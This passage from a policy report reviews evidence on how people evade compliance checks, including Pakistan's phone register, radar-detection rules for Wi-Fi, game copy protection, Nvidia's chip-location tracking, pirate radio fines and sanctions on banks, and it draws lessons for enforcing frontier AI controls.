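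Lawful supply rose 63% from 2018 to 2019 and had more than doubled by 2020. But 2018 was a low starting point because supply had fallen for the previous two years. Compared with 2016, supply was 30% higher in 2019 and 76% higher in 2020.

Pakistan was also building a phone industry. Khalid describes the totals as imports plus local assembly, although the Pakistani newspaper report *Mobile phone imports jump 90pc* (Dawn, 2020) calls them imports. If Khalid is right, local assembly supplied 6.5 million of the 10.8 million extra phones in 2019. The PTA says blocking made local assembly worthwhile by removing smuggled competition. That is plausible, but assembly had already tripled in 2018. The government's manufacturing policy, which gave assemblers tax relief, can't explain the 2019 rise because the cabinet approved it only in June 2020. It may explain some of the later growth, as may the pandemic,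 when more people needed a phone for work or school.

Tax revenue rose faster than the number of phones. Khalid gives 22 billion rupees for 2018 and 54 billion for 2019, or roughly 1,300 and 1,900 rupees per phone. The per-phone amounts are approximate because the revenue figures are for fiscal years and the phone counts are for calendar years. Higher tax rates, more expensive phones and a weaker rupee could all have raised revenue per phone without any change in smuggling.

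None of these figures measures smuggling, which the system was meant to reduce. If Pakistanis bought 35 million phones in both 2018 and 2019, the smuggled share fell from 51% to 20%. If purchases instead grew from 25 million to 36 million, it fell only from 31% to 22%. The PTA also had an interest in a good result, since it built the system and was promoting it abroad as a model.

The number of blocked phones is better evidence that the networks refused service. By mid-2021 the system had blocked 26 million fake or replica phones, in a country with about 169 million mobile subscriptions. It had also blocked 175,000 phones reported stolen.

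### Copied identity numbers

The system identifies a phone by the device number the phone sends, so smugglers gave unregistered phones the device numbers of registered ones. By July 2021 the PTA had found 880,780 copied device numbers in use with 5.28 million subscriber numbers, an average of about six subscriber numbers for each copied device number.

That is about 3% of Pakistan's mobile subscriptions. The share of phones with copied identities could be lower, because one phone can hold two SIM cards and one user of each copied number may be its rightful owner. It could also be higher, because the PTA can count only the copies it has noticed, and a copied number used by two people in different cities is easy to miss.

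Copying also seems to have grown faster than cruder forms of evasion. Dawn reported 657,645 copied numbers and 24.3 million blocked fakes in December 2020. By the following July, copies had risen by 34% and fakes by 7%. Better detection could explain part of the difference, but the deterrence model also predicts this pattern, because blocking made an ordinary smuggled phone worthless and left a copied identity as the remaining way to sell it.

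Critics have complained that the system hurts innocent buyers. A customer can't tell by looking whether a phone's number is a copy, and the phone may work for months before the operator blocks it, by which time the seller has the money. The owner of a lawful phone can also run into trouble when somebody else copies its number. Many of the 5.28 million subscribers were therefore noncompliant without evading anything.

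### Wi-Fi that must make way for weather radar

In 2003 regulators opened frequencies used by weather radars to Wi-Fi equipment, on condition that the equipment detect the radars and avoid their frequencies. An access point, the device that runs a wireless network, must listen for radar signals for a minute before using one of these channels. If it later detects a radar, the whole network must leave the channel within ten seconds and stay off it for at least 30 minutes. The rule requires no changes to the radars, so the check depends entirely on equipment owned by the people it restricts.

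American officials tested prototypes from three manufacturers in 2004. *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment* (Sanders, Drocella and colleagues, 2019), a history by government engineers who worked on the scheme, reports that most of the detection software recognised only the radar signals listed in the draft test procedure. Officials then randomised the signals, over the industry's objections. The manufacturers may not have intended to cheat, since the published signals were the best description they had of radars whose exact details were partly secret. But equipment that passed the original test could have failed to detect a real radar. An agency that licensed AI models using a published set of test questions would have the same problem.

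The equipment went on sale in 2006. In early 2009 the US aviation authority reported interference with weather radars at several airports. These radars warn pilots of wind shear, a sudden change in wind that can bring down an aircraft during landing.

Some of the interference came from deliberate rule-breaking. Small internet providers used the equipment for outdoor links between buildings, and a menu let them choose the country of operation. Word spread that choosing "Brazil" turned off radar detection, which most countries didn't require. That removed the one-minute wait and the interruptions when a network changed channel. Other providers fitted stronger antennas than the rules allowed, to reach more distant customers.

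Some failures were unintentional. A 2008 software update from one manufacturer disabled radar detection, and the official test signals did not cover every real radar. Devices don't need a new test after an update, and the government laboratory could afford only a few spot checks a year.

The FCC suspended approval of new devices for nearly three years and made manufacturers lock the country setting. In April 2014 it required them to secure the software of all such devices against modification.

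### Interference after the software rule

Sanders and colleagues list 53 FCC enforcement actions for radar interference in the United States between January 2007 and September 2019. There were 31 from 2010 to 2013, about eight a year, and 17 in the five and a half years after the April 2014 order, about three a year. Nobody has published a yearly count of the interference itself.

The fall fits the idea that the software rule worked, but enforcement actions measure what the FCC did, not how many devices interfered. One company in San Juan, Puerto Rico, accounts for four of the 53 actions, because a single case can produce a proposed fine, a final fine, an appeal and a settlement. The cluster in 2010–2013 also reflects a campaign that followed the 2009 complaints. Interference had not ended by 2019, when the FCC took four actions, all in Puerto Rico, one of the places where the problem first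 appeared. The FCC proposed fining three internet providers there $25,000 each, according to an announcement relayed in *FCC Takes Action Against WISPs That Interfered with FCC Weather Radar* (Donelan, 2019).

One would expect a slow decline, because the 2014 rule couldn't affect devices already on rooftops. Manufacturers informally estimated that half of their units were still in use ten years after sale.

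Europe's figures are worse, even though European standards had banned user access to the detection controls several years before the American rule. National regulators reported more than 200 cases of radar interference in 2012, according to *The Current Status of DFS (Dynamic Frequency Selection)* (2014), a report from ECC, the committee that coordinates radio rules in Europe. In a later questionnaire, the committee's parent association of European regulators, CEPT, found about 554 cases in 24 countries and concluded that interference had increased. The number of outdoor Wi-Fi links was also growing, so the rate per device may have fallen, and the two surveys may have counted cases differently.

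Officials solved many of the European cases by changing settings, including switching detection back on. This was possible only because some equipment still let its operator change these settings, despite the ban. According to CEPT guidance, a considerable number of cases involved intentional illegal use or equipment that broke the rules.

Manufacturers were responsible for part of this. In a joint European market check reported in 2019, 35% of the Wi-Fi devices inspected failed technical requirements and 85% failed administrative ones such as correct markings. Baldini (2022), in *An analysis of issues related to radio frequency coexistence*, a report for the European Commission, adds that 25% failed the test of whether they keep checking for radar while in use, and warns that a device can fail a technical test without ever interfering with a radar. The 35% applies only to the inspected devices,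 which inspectors may have picked because they suspected them.

Sanders and colleagues concluded that if installers can disable a feature like this, some will, even if they expect to be fined eventually. The American figures suggest that locking the software helped somewhat. The European figures provide no evidence that banning user controls was enough, and in 2022 Baldini still described the interference as unresolved.

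### How long copy protection lasts

Computer game publishers have a similar problem, since the player owns the machine that runs the check. Denuvo, the best-known protection for PC games, ties each copy to the buyer's computer through online activation and places further checks throughout the game's code. Once one cracker has found and defeated those checks, anybody can download the altered game.

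In a 2024 paper, William Volckmann studied what a crack costs the publisher, using 86 games released with Denuvo between 2014 and 2022. Cracks arrived at different times after release, so Volckmann could compare the sales of cracked and uncracked games. Because publishers don't release weekly sales, he estimated them from user reviews and player numbers on Steam, the largest PC game store.

Games whose copy protection was cracked soon after release lost about 20% of their total revenue on average. Games whose protection lasted at least 12 weeks lost roughly nothing, because most people willing to pay had already bought the game by then.

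Crackers choose their targets, so the comparison isn't a random experiment. They may start with popular games, whose sales follow a different path from those of obscure ones. Reviews could also mislead if a crack leads annoyed customers to write more or fewer of them. The 20% figure is for revenue, and the share of players who copied the game could be far higher, since many of them would never have paid.

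Protection has lasted from days to more than six months. Crackers broke *Resident Evil 7* five days after its release in 2017, but took from January to August 2016 to break *Rise of the Tomb Raider*. A few weeks of delay is valuable to a game publisher because sales are concentrated soon after release. A similar delay would help much less with AI chips, which stay useful for years, or with a model whose weights anyone could copy once the protection failed.

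### Activation and subscriptions

Online activation is weaker still when the company doesn't act on the result. Microsoft could tell which of the Windows 7 machines in Athey and Stern's study were failing its licence checks, yet it kept sending them automatic updates. There was a sensible reason for this, since leaving pirated machines without security fixes would also have put paying customers at risk from viruses.

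Subscriptions let a seller withhold more from unlicensed users. In 2013 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, stopped selling new versions of its design programs outright and moved customers to monthly payments. The programs still run on the customer's computer, and crackers still produce working copies, but Adobe can deny anyone without an account the features that run on its servers. Adobe's revenue fell from $4.4 billion in 2012 to $4.1 billion in 2013, then rose to $5.9 billion by 2016.

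The technical check may explain some of that. But a monthly fee of around $50 also replaced a one-off price of up to $2,600 for the full set of programs, which made paying much easier for students and freelancers. Adobe's marketing software was growing at the same time. The price cut and the server checks both made copying less worthwhile, and the revenue figures can't separate their effects. BSA's worldwide figures don't help either. They show a fall of two points while much of the industry was making the same change, but a fall that small is within the method's error.

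### Names behind Android apps

Google's new check covers who made an app but doesn't test what the app does, so by itself it wouldn't have kept out the image-faking apps that passed app review. It is mainly useful against repeat offenders, who can come back under a new name after a store bans them.

Since 30 September 2026, certified Android phones (those that ship with Google's services) in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have blocked normal installation of apps whose developers haven't registered an identity with Google. The block covers seven stores, including Google's own and those of Samsung and Xiaomi, according to Android Developers' *Android developer verification*. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate by F-Droid, an open-source app store, that certified phones make up more than 95%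 of Android devices outside China. Google is therefore a chokepoint for nearly every Android developer who wants customers outside China.

The rule is less strict than the one Google first announced. The Android Developers Blog (2025) said that from September 2026 any app installed on a certified phone in the four countries must come from a verified developer. After protests, Google kept a way to install unregistered apps from outside the stores, but deliberately added extra steps, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Installing an app from a connected computer works as before.

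The extra steps are a compromise between hobbyists, who want to install anything, and potential fraud victims, whom a caller might talk into installing a fake banking app. A longer procedure gives the victim time to think, but it doesn't stop a user who really wants the app. A criminal could also register with a stolen or borrowed identity, much as Pakistani smugglers used the numbers of lawful phones.

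The check has been running for only two months, too short a time to judge it. But unlike Pakistan's rollout, this one has a comparison group of similar countries without the check. If harmful installations fell by 30% in Thailand and by 10% in Vietnam over the same period, the check would probably account for about 20 percentage points of Thailand's decline. Google plans to extend the rule worldwide and to all sources of apps from January 2027, so this comparison will soon be impossible (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

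### Where the chips are

An AI chip's serial number doesn't show which country the chip is in. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing on smuggling, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run software that helps locate their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system, called Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. The system combines server data with the time messages take to travel.

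Travel time is useful because nobody can send a signal faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond. If a chip answers a message within t milliseconds, the signal had to go there and back, so:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × t

If Nvidia sends a message from Singapore to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia and the answer arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer.

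A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network can also cause a delay. A smuggler can make a nearby chip look distant, but would want to do the reverse, which is impossible. The weak point is confirming which chip answered. If somebody could extract the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in Shanghai. This would be equivalent to Pakistan's copied IMEIs, although a key locked inside a chip should be much harder to copy.

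A simpler way to evade the check is to turn the software off or disconnect the server. Nvidia would see that the chip had stopped reporting, and it could ask the customer for an explanation and stop selling to them, but it would not know where the chip had gone. Chips also stop reporting when they break or when data centres shut down for maintenance. If 2% of 100,000 chips were offline for such reasons at any moment, Nvidia would have 2,000 to investigate, and a smuggled batch of 500 could go unnoticed among them for a while.

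Coverage is small so far. Even if all 100,000 chips were B200s, they would amount to about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The requirement covers newer cloud companies, and a trading firm that buys servers for resale might not count as one. When Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025, it would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The requirement is less than a week old, so there are no results yet.

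The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by requiring a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put it in writing, but Nvidia's own rollout less than three weeks later supports Foster's account.

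The bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is probably among them. The choice between its three options matters a great deal, because a statement from the company that holds the chips is only self-declaration, which the tax evidence shows can work badly.

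### Who can refuse, and who owns the device

| Check | Who can refuse service | Where the facts come from | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's phone register | Mobile operators | Number sent by the phone | Copied numbers |
| Radar detection in Wi-Fi | Nobody | Operator's own equipment | Wrong country setting, altered devices |
| Denuvo | Only the game itself | Player's own computer | Cracks, after days or months |
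| Adobe subscriptions | Adobe, for features on its servers | Adobe's account records | Cracked copies without those features |
| Android verification | The phone, for normal installs | Google's register of developers | Slower route, or a connected computer |
| Nvidia's location software | Nvidia, for future sales | Customer's servers and signal delay | Switching the software off |

Pakistan's system has the strongest evidence of working, because operators could refuse service to a phone whatever its owner wanted. People evaded it mainly through the one fact that the phone itself supplied. Adobe can likewise refuse access to its server features, but how much this mattered can't be measured from revenue figures. Radar detection and Denuvo both relied on a device that belonged to the person being checked, and both failed often, although Denuvo's failures sometimes came too late to cost the publisher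 much.

The Android check is harder to classify because three parties are involved. Google checks the developer, but the phone belongs to the user. A warning and a delay may be enough against a malicious app, since the user also wants to keep it off the phone, but a user who wants a banned or pirated app will take the slower route. Apple's tracking rule worked so completely partly because iPhone owners had no reason to help apps get round it.

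Like the internet providers with their rooftop Wi-Fi, Nvidia's customers own the equipment and can switch the software off, but they can't shorten the signal delay. If future chips stopped working without regular confirmation of their location, customers also couldn't switch off the location check and keep using the chips. Chips already in use wouldn't have that feature, and smugglers would have years to sell them.

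Most frontier AI rules today have no technical check that blocks a developer who hasn't complied. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company could refuse to start a very large training run without proof of registration, much as a mobile operator refuses to connect an unregistered phone. That wouldn't work for Google, which trains its models in its own data centres. A check on Google's training runs would have to rely on Google's own equipment, or on officials who can inspect it.

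## Before-and-after evidence on penalties, prices and liability for intermediaries

A cloud company that refused to start an unregistered training run would lose a big customer, so it has little reason to check unless it is legally liable for serving violators. Lawmakers have imposed this kind of liability on landlords, phone companies, banks and internet providers. They have also raised fines on violators, and in some markets the lawful alternative became cheaper or easier to get. To judge each case, we need to know how evasion changed afterward, how long the change lasted and where the evaders went.

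### Fines of $2 million for pirate radio

The US PIRATE Act of January 2020 raised the maximum fine for unlicensed broadcasting to $100,000 for a single violation and $2 million in total. In *Statement of David L. Donovan* (2018), Donovan told Congress on behalf of New York's broadcasters that their region might have more than 100 pirate stations. Most of those the FCC caught received only a written warning. Radio Ink's *What Is The FCC Doing About New York-Area Pirates?* (2016) reports that engineers counted 76 pirate stations in the Bronx, Brooklyn, Newark and Paterson alone. Brooklyn had 29, 58% more than a year earlier.

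The FCC publishes its enforcement actions but no count of pirate stations, so the effect of the higher fines is unknown. The New York State Broadcasters Association has asked the agency how many stations went off the air. Enforcement actions are a poor substitute for that number, because FCC warnings and fines against pirates fell from more than 400 in 2010 to somewhat more than 100 in 2015 while broadcasters were finding more stations.

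The law also changed the fine much more than the risk of being caught. According to FCC (2022), Congress provided no money to carry out the law, which would cost an estimated $11 million, and the pandemic began soon after the law passed. Regular sweeps of the worst-affected cities started only in late 2022.

FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists a fine of $2,391,097 against an operator in North Miami, the largest of the fiscal year. It also lists three settlements:

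| Location | Paid at once | Due if the operator broadcasts again |
|---|---|---|
| Hazleton, Pennsylvania | $6,000 | $34,000 |
| Brockton, Massachusetts | $10,000 | $587,775 |
| Miami, Florida | $10,000 | $347,665 |

The three operators paid $26,000, or 2.6% of the combined total. The suspended sums can still come due for 20 years, which is a sensible design because the FCC collects something now and returning to the air becomes expensive. But an operator who can't pay $587,775 today probably won't have it later. The North Miami operator had been on the air since at least 2012 and asked for a reduction, citing poverty. A $2 million fine may deter someone with few assets no more than a $50,000 fine would.

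Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year* reports that the FCC proposed about $14.5 million in pirate radio fines between January 2021 and December 2024 and imposed $5.5 million. The FCC had not reported whether it collected any of that money.

FCC fines may now become harder to collect. On 4 June 2026, in a case brought by phone companies, the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's power to issue fines, because the fines are not binding on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a recipient has to pay only if the Justice Department sues within five years and wins a jury trial. Until then, no interest accrues and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the recipient. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may decline to pay and wait for a lawsuit. The FCC had already complained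 in the 1970s about depending on the Justice Department to punish unlicensed CB users.

If Congress let the Commerce Department fine AI developers, the department might have to follow the same route. But a frontier developer can pay the fine and would usually rather avoid a public trial. The pirate radio record is therefore weak evidence about large fines on rich companies, even apart from the missing count of stations.

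### French warnings to file sharers

Economists have measured the effect of a new penalty on music piracy, with conflicting results. Under a 2009 French law, internet subscribers whose connections were used to share copyrighted files received warnings and could eventually be cut off. Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen compared iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries. French song sales rose 22.5% relative to the others, and album sales rose 25%. The rise began while the law was in the news, before the authorities had sent any warnings, so people seem to have responded to the threat of being penalized.

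A survey-based study by Arnold, Darmon, Dejean and Pénard found that France's Hadopi law had no effect on whether people pirated or how much. This could be true even if the law raised iTunes sales by a fifth, because lawful downloads were still a small market and a few converted pirates could produce that increase while barely changing the total amount of piracy. France dropped internet disconnection as a penalty in 2013.

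### Landlords of pirate stations

The PIRATE Act also lets the FCC fine property owners who knowingly allow a pirate to broadcast from their buildings. A landlord is easier to punish than a pirate because a building has value and can't be moved. In a typical case, described in the FCC's *Notice of Illegal Pirate Radio Broadcasting*, agents traced a signal on 91.9 MHz to a property in Queens in January 2026 and again in March, then wrote to its owners.

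The FCC sent 45 such notices in fiscal 2023 (the New York broadcasters quote 44), 41 in 2024 and 28 in 2025. The fall could mean that landlords are evicting pirates or just that the FCC is sending fewer letters. The FCC told Congress that pirates often stop for a while and then return, so even a count of pirate stations soon after the notices would overstate their effect.

Homes for Haringey, which manages council housing in one London borough, reported a clearer result. In a statement carried by the London newspaper Parikiaki (2015), it said pirate radio stations had been broadcasting from 19 of its sites, and that there were none less than a year after it began working with Ofcom, the British communications regulator.

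The landlord was reporting its own success and counted only buildings it managed, so a station could have moved to a private roof or the next borough without being counted. Official totals might not show such a move either, because councils don't have to tell Ofcom about their raids. Gulf Times reports that neighbouring Hackney dismantled 29 masts and transmitters in 12 months, and that Ofcom's records included five of them.

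London still had pirate radio stations in 2024/25, when Ofcom recorded 23 enforcement actions in the city, against 29 in 2018/19 (*Freedom of Information request*, 2025). Even that small decline is doubtful, because Ofcom changed its recording method in 2022. Lawful outlets were expanding over the same period, with the launch of 64 cheap local digital radio networks covering 30% of British adults (Ofcom, 2024).

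### Nigeria's fine on a phone company

Nigerian mobile operators must register the owner of every SIM card, partly so that police can trace kidnappers and fraudsters. In October 2015 the regulator, the NCC, fined the largest operator, MTN, for missing a deadline to disconnect about 5.1 million unregistered lines. *How MTN got into so much trouble in Nigeria* (Cairns, 2015) reported that the NCC charged 200,000 naira per line, or about $1,000. The total of 1.04 trillion naira ($5.2 billion) was more than twice the annual profit of the whole MTN group.

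After MTN negotiated, the fine fell to $3.4 billion, rose to $3.9 billion, and was settled in June 2016 for 330 billion naira, then worth $1.67 billion, according to ITWeb Africa's *MTN Nigeria settles fine*. MTN paid in instalments until May 2019. The naira lost about a third of its dollar value during that time, so MTN probably paid around $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the original fine. The penalty was still heavy. At its June 2016 value, the settlement came to about $330 per line, more than five years of revenue from a customer spending $5 a month.

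TeleGeography's *Nigeria* credits the fine with prompting MTN to disconnect millions of lines with incomplete documents. But registration across the industry remained poor. Adesoji (2019), in *NCC records 95.7m invalid SIM registration, crooked operators to face prosecution*, reported that 95.7 million of the 151.4 million registration records made since 2011, or 63.2%, were invalid. Most had unusable photographs or fingerprints. The operators' association replied that its members had used the template the NCC gave them.

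The 63.2% shows that operators can fill a register with entries that identify nobody. It doesn't show that the fine failed, because it covers all operators and includes records from before the fine. Some agents also sold SIM cards they had already registered in another name. These lines looked compliant while their users stayed anonymous, much like smuggled phones with copied identity numbers in Pakistan.

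In September 2019 the communications minister threatened to block every improperly registered line still in use. Officials put the number at 9.2 million, far below the 95.7 million bad records, presumably because many of those records belonged to dead lines. By the deadline, operators had revalidated 6.83 million lines and blocked 2.28 million, according to Nairametrics (2019). Most of the corrections came within a week, at nearly a million a day. Operators probably made some of them by tidying their files, since it is hard to collect new fingerprints from that many people so quickly. MTN disconnected another 4.2 million lines in February 2024 under Nigeria's later rule that each line be linked to a national identity number.

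### Banks that handle Russia's military imports

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies banned the export of many goods to Russia. They prioritized 50 types with military uses, including processors and precision machine tools. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) compared Russian imports of banned and other goods before and after the invasion. Russian imports of banned goods from the countries that banned them fell 55%, but total imports of those goods fell only 27% through 2023. Other suppliers replaced up to half of the loss.

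Not all of that replacement was evasion. *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, 2025) estimates that Chinese producers' own goods made up 59.7% of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, and a Chinese company selling its own product generally breaks no Western rule. Another 24.9% were goods that companies from the sanctioning countries made abroad, and 14.2% were made in those countries and re-exported through places such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

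In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut foreign banks off from the US financial system if they handled payments for Russia's military imports. A bank earns little from any one payment and could lose its whole business. If it makes $10,000 on a transfer and losing access would cost it $1 billion, the transfer isn't worth making once the chance of being cut off exceeds 1 in 100,000.

| Exports to Russia | Before | After |
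|---|---|---|
| Turkey, high-priority goods | $26.5 million a month, just before the threat | $4.5 million in July 2024 |
| India, one group of high-priority goods | $137 million in August 2024 | $7 million in September 2024 |
| China, all goods | Growing until early 2024 | Down 16% in March and 13.5% in April 2024 on a year earlier |

The 83% fall in Turkey's exports of high-priority goods to Russia, from figures in Militarnyi's *Turkey Restricts Export of Key Military-Related Products to Russia*, is the best of these results. Turkey's total exports to Russia fell by 28.3% in the first half of 2024, according to Economichna Pravda's *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%* (2024). High-priority goods fell far more than other trade, as one would expect if the threat worked. The wider decline also suggests that banks refused lawful payments along with forbidden ones. The Moscow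 Times (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that some of the goods were thought to reach Russia through Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, so the 83% overstates the fall in what Russia received from Turkey.

India's figures come from Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a Kyiv School of Economics study. In 2023 India sold Russia $1–10 million of these goods in an average month, mostly electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras. The surge came after Washington threatened the world's banks, so some trade may have moved to India because Turkish banks withdrew. An American official reportedly warned India's banking association in July 2024, but exports still rose in August before collapsing in September. The warning may have taken two months to work, or a few large orders may have ended.

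The effect on China faded within months. Carnegie Endowment (2024) names eight Chinese banks that stopped accepting Russian payments entirely, and the average payment took 18 days to process. Yet Russia's imports from China were down only slightly more than 1% over the first half of 2024, and bankers told Reuters that payments in "priority areas" still went through smoothly, according to The Moscow Times (2024). In July China sent Russia $377 million of high-priority goods, more than 80 times Turkey's total.

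The United States could hardly carry out its threat to cut off China's largest banks, because doing so would also stop American companies from paying Chinese factories. An economist quoted in a New York Times analysis, reprinted by Deccan Herald, called the banks nearly "unsanctionable". In a smaller workaround, the Russian bank VTB advertised transfers of up to a million roubles a day into accounts on the Chinese payment service Alipay, whose owner denied any ties to VTB.

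Hilgenstock calls the order one of the most effective measures against Russia and writes that it needed no enforcement action in almost two years. The US Treasury did sanction a Kyrgyz bank, Keremet, in January 2025 over a scheme to help Russia make payments. Even so, sanctioning one small bank is little enforcement for a change in behaviour across several countries.

A similar limit could apply to AI. Only a few cloud companies can rent out the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs, and governments depend on some of them. A threat to shut down one that a government depends on would not be credible, but a threat to fine it would be, since most of these companies are American and subject to American courts.

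### What evasion cost Russia

Russia also paid more. *From sanctions to price surges* (2025), a study by Korhonen and Simola of the Bank of Finland, found that Chinese prices for controlled goods rose 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024 and 9% for other buyers, as reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Across 14 exporting countries, the rise averaged 75%. Russian spending on Chinese ball bearings grew 76% while the quantity fell 13%, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, so the average price doubled. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French research centre CEPII, puts the increase for strategic goods at 122% and attributes most of the general rise in Russia's import prices to larger exporter margins.

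These increases resemble the markup on smuggled Nvidia chips. But average prices can mislead, because they also rise when a buyer switches to more expensive models.

The prices are better evidence that the export bans had an effect than that the threat to banks did. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) calculate in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, their update of the Kyiv study, that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid. Most of the early increase came in 2023, and there was no immediate rise after the December threat. Russia's premium over world prices, across all suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war, so the fourfold figure reflects Russia's dependence on one seller.

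Higher prices also mean that the value of imports understates the fall in quantity. The Kyiv researchers found that the value of Russia's high-priority imports fell by more than half for an extended period. If the value halved and prices rose 75%, the quantity fell by about 71%. The trade data leave out some routes, notably through the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of these goods in 2023. Western components still turn up regularly in Russian weapons.

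### Blocking one pirate site or 53

British courts can order internet providers to block websites that offer pirated films and music. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) studied three rounds of these orders, comparing people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

Blocking a single popular site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012 did not increase the use of lawful services. Its users went to other pirate sites or got around the block. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 did move people to lawful services, and the 2014 round raised the affected users' visits to paid streaming services by 7–12%. In an earlier paper on the 53 sites, Danaher, Smith and Telang found that visits to those sites fell by about 90% and the affected users' total piracy fell by 22%. Pirates can replace one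 blocked site with a few minutes of searching, but when dozens are blocked together, subscribing to a lawful service may be less trouble than finding replacements.

These studies followed users for only months. The research group received funding from the film industry, which lobbies for blocking, but comparing groups of users leaves less room for bias than BSA's estimates of software copying did. Independent evidence from Germany is less encouraging. After police shut down the streaming site kino.to in 2011, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert found that its users pirated about 30% less over the next four weeks, while their use of lawful services rose only 2.5%. New pirate sites soon replaced it.

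### When the lawful version disappears or gets cheaper

In December 2007 the American television network NBC withdrew its programmes from Apple's iTunes store after a dispute. Danaher, Dhanasobhon, Smith and Telang compared piracy of NBC's programmes with piracy of other networks' programmes, which stayed on sale. Piracy of NBC's programmes rose 11.4%. The extra downloads were about twice the number of lawful purchases before the withdrawal, perhaps because people who had learned to pirate one programme went on to pirate others. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy fell by less than it had risen, and the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The withdrawal apparently led some viewers into a habit of piracy that continued after lawful sales resumed.

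An 11.4% rise also means that most of the piracy did not depend on whether iTunes sold the programmes. Streaming, which offers far more for one monthly price, may have had a larger effect. Aguiar and Waldfogel found that Spotify displaced both music piracy and paid downloads, so a cheap lawful service can reduce evasion without much increasing sellers' revenue. The cut in the CB licence fee is of little use as evidence because it coincided with a craze for the radios.

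The official price of international phone calls itself drives evasion. Operators in the receiving country charge for each incoming minute. Smugglers avoid this charge by carrying calls over the internet to a "SIM box", a device full of local SIM cards, which passes them on as cheap local calls. If the official charge is 8.8 cents a minute and a local call costs 1 cent, the smuggler can make nearly 8 cents a minute. If the official charge is 2 cents, the smuggler can make at most 1 cent.

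Pakistan raised its charge on incoming international calls from about 2 cents to 8.8 cents in October 2012, and recorded minutes fell by more than half. Much of that traffic went to SIM boxes, some went to internet calling apps, and some people called less. The government moved to end the scheme in 2014. In the same year, several East African countries capped the charges on calls between them, and recorded traffic grew several-fold. Some of it had probably been passing through SIM boxes, but cheaper calls also lead people to talk more. The direction of the effect of price on evasion is clear, but its size is not, because recorded minutes don't separate rerouted calls from changes in how much people talk.

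The burden of a frontier AI licence would be mostly delay. The evidence on films and phone calls suggests that slow licensing would increase evasion, and NBC's experience suggests that speeding it up later might not undo that increase.

### Which evidence is strongest

The table puts the measures in order of how well the evidence supports them, which differs from the order of their measured effects.

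| Measure | Measured effect | How long it lasted | Where evasion went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet providers block many sites at once | Total piracy down 22% among affected users | Months, as far as studies followed it | Unblocked sites |
| Lawful supply available or cheaper | Piracy up 11% when NBC left iTunes | Little reversal after nine months | Pirate downloads; SIM boxes for calls |
| Threat to cut banks off | Turkish exports of key goods down 83% | At least eight months; faded in China | Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan, perhaps India |
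| Fine on a phone company | Millions of lines disconnected | Bad records remained in 2019 | SIM cards registered in other names |
| Duties on landlords | 19 pirate sites to none in one borough | Under a year reported | Unknown |
| Larger fines on violators | None measured for pirate radio; disputed for French piracy | Unknown | Stations that stop and return |

The studies of blocking and of NBC come first because each has a comparison group that the change barely affected. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by much more, but that evidence is one country's trade figures from a period when the war and Russia's economy were also changing. The landlord and phone company cases have no comparison group.

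Large fines come last because their effects have been poorly measured, but they may well work against companies with money to lose. MTN is the closest case to a frontier developer because it was a big, licensed company with known offices and a prospective public listing. It paid more than a billion dollars and disconnected the lines. The fine did far less to make the registration records accurate, which inspectors can check only entry by entry.

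## Estimated noncompliance with the three frontier AI controls

A frontier developer, like Nigeria's phone operators, could complete the visible part of registration but file inaccurate details. It could also not file at all, or lawfully arrange its work so that the rule doesn't apply. These three outcomes need separate estimates.

Nobody has measured noncompliance with any of the three frontier AI controls, so the percentages here are judgements. Each starts from the closest past case and is adjusted in explicit steps, so anyone who disagrees with a step can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

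### Five leading developers and about 20 followers

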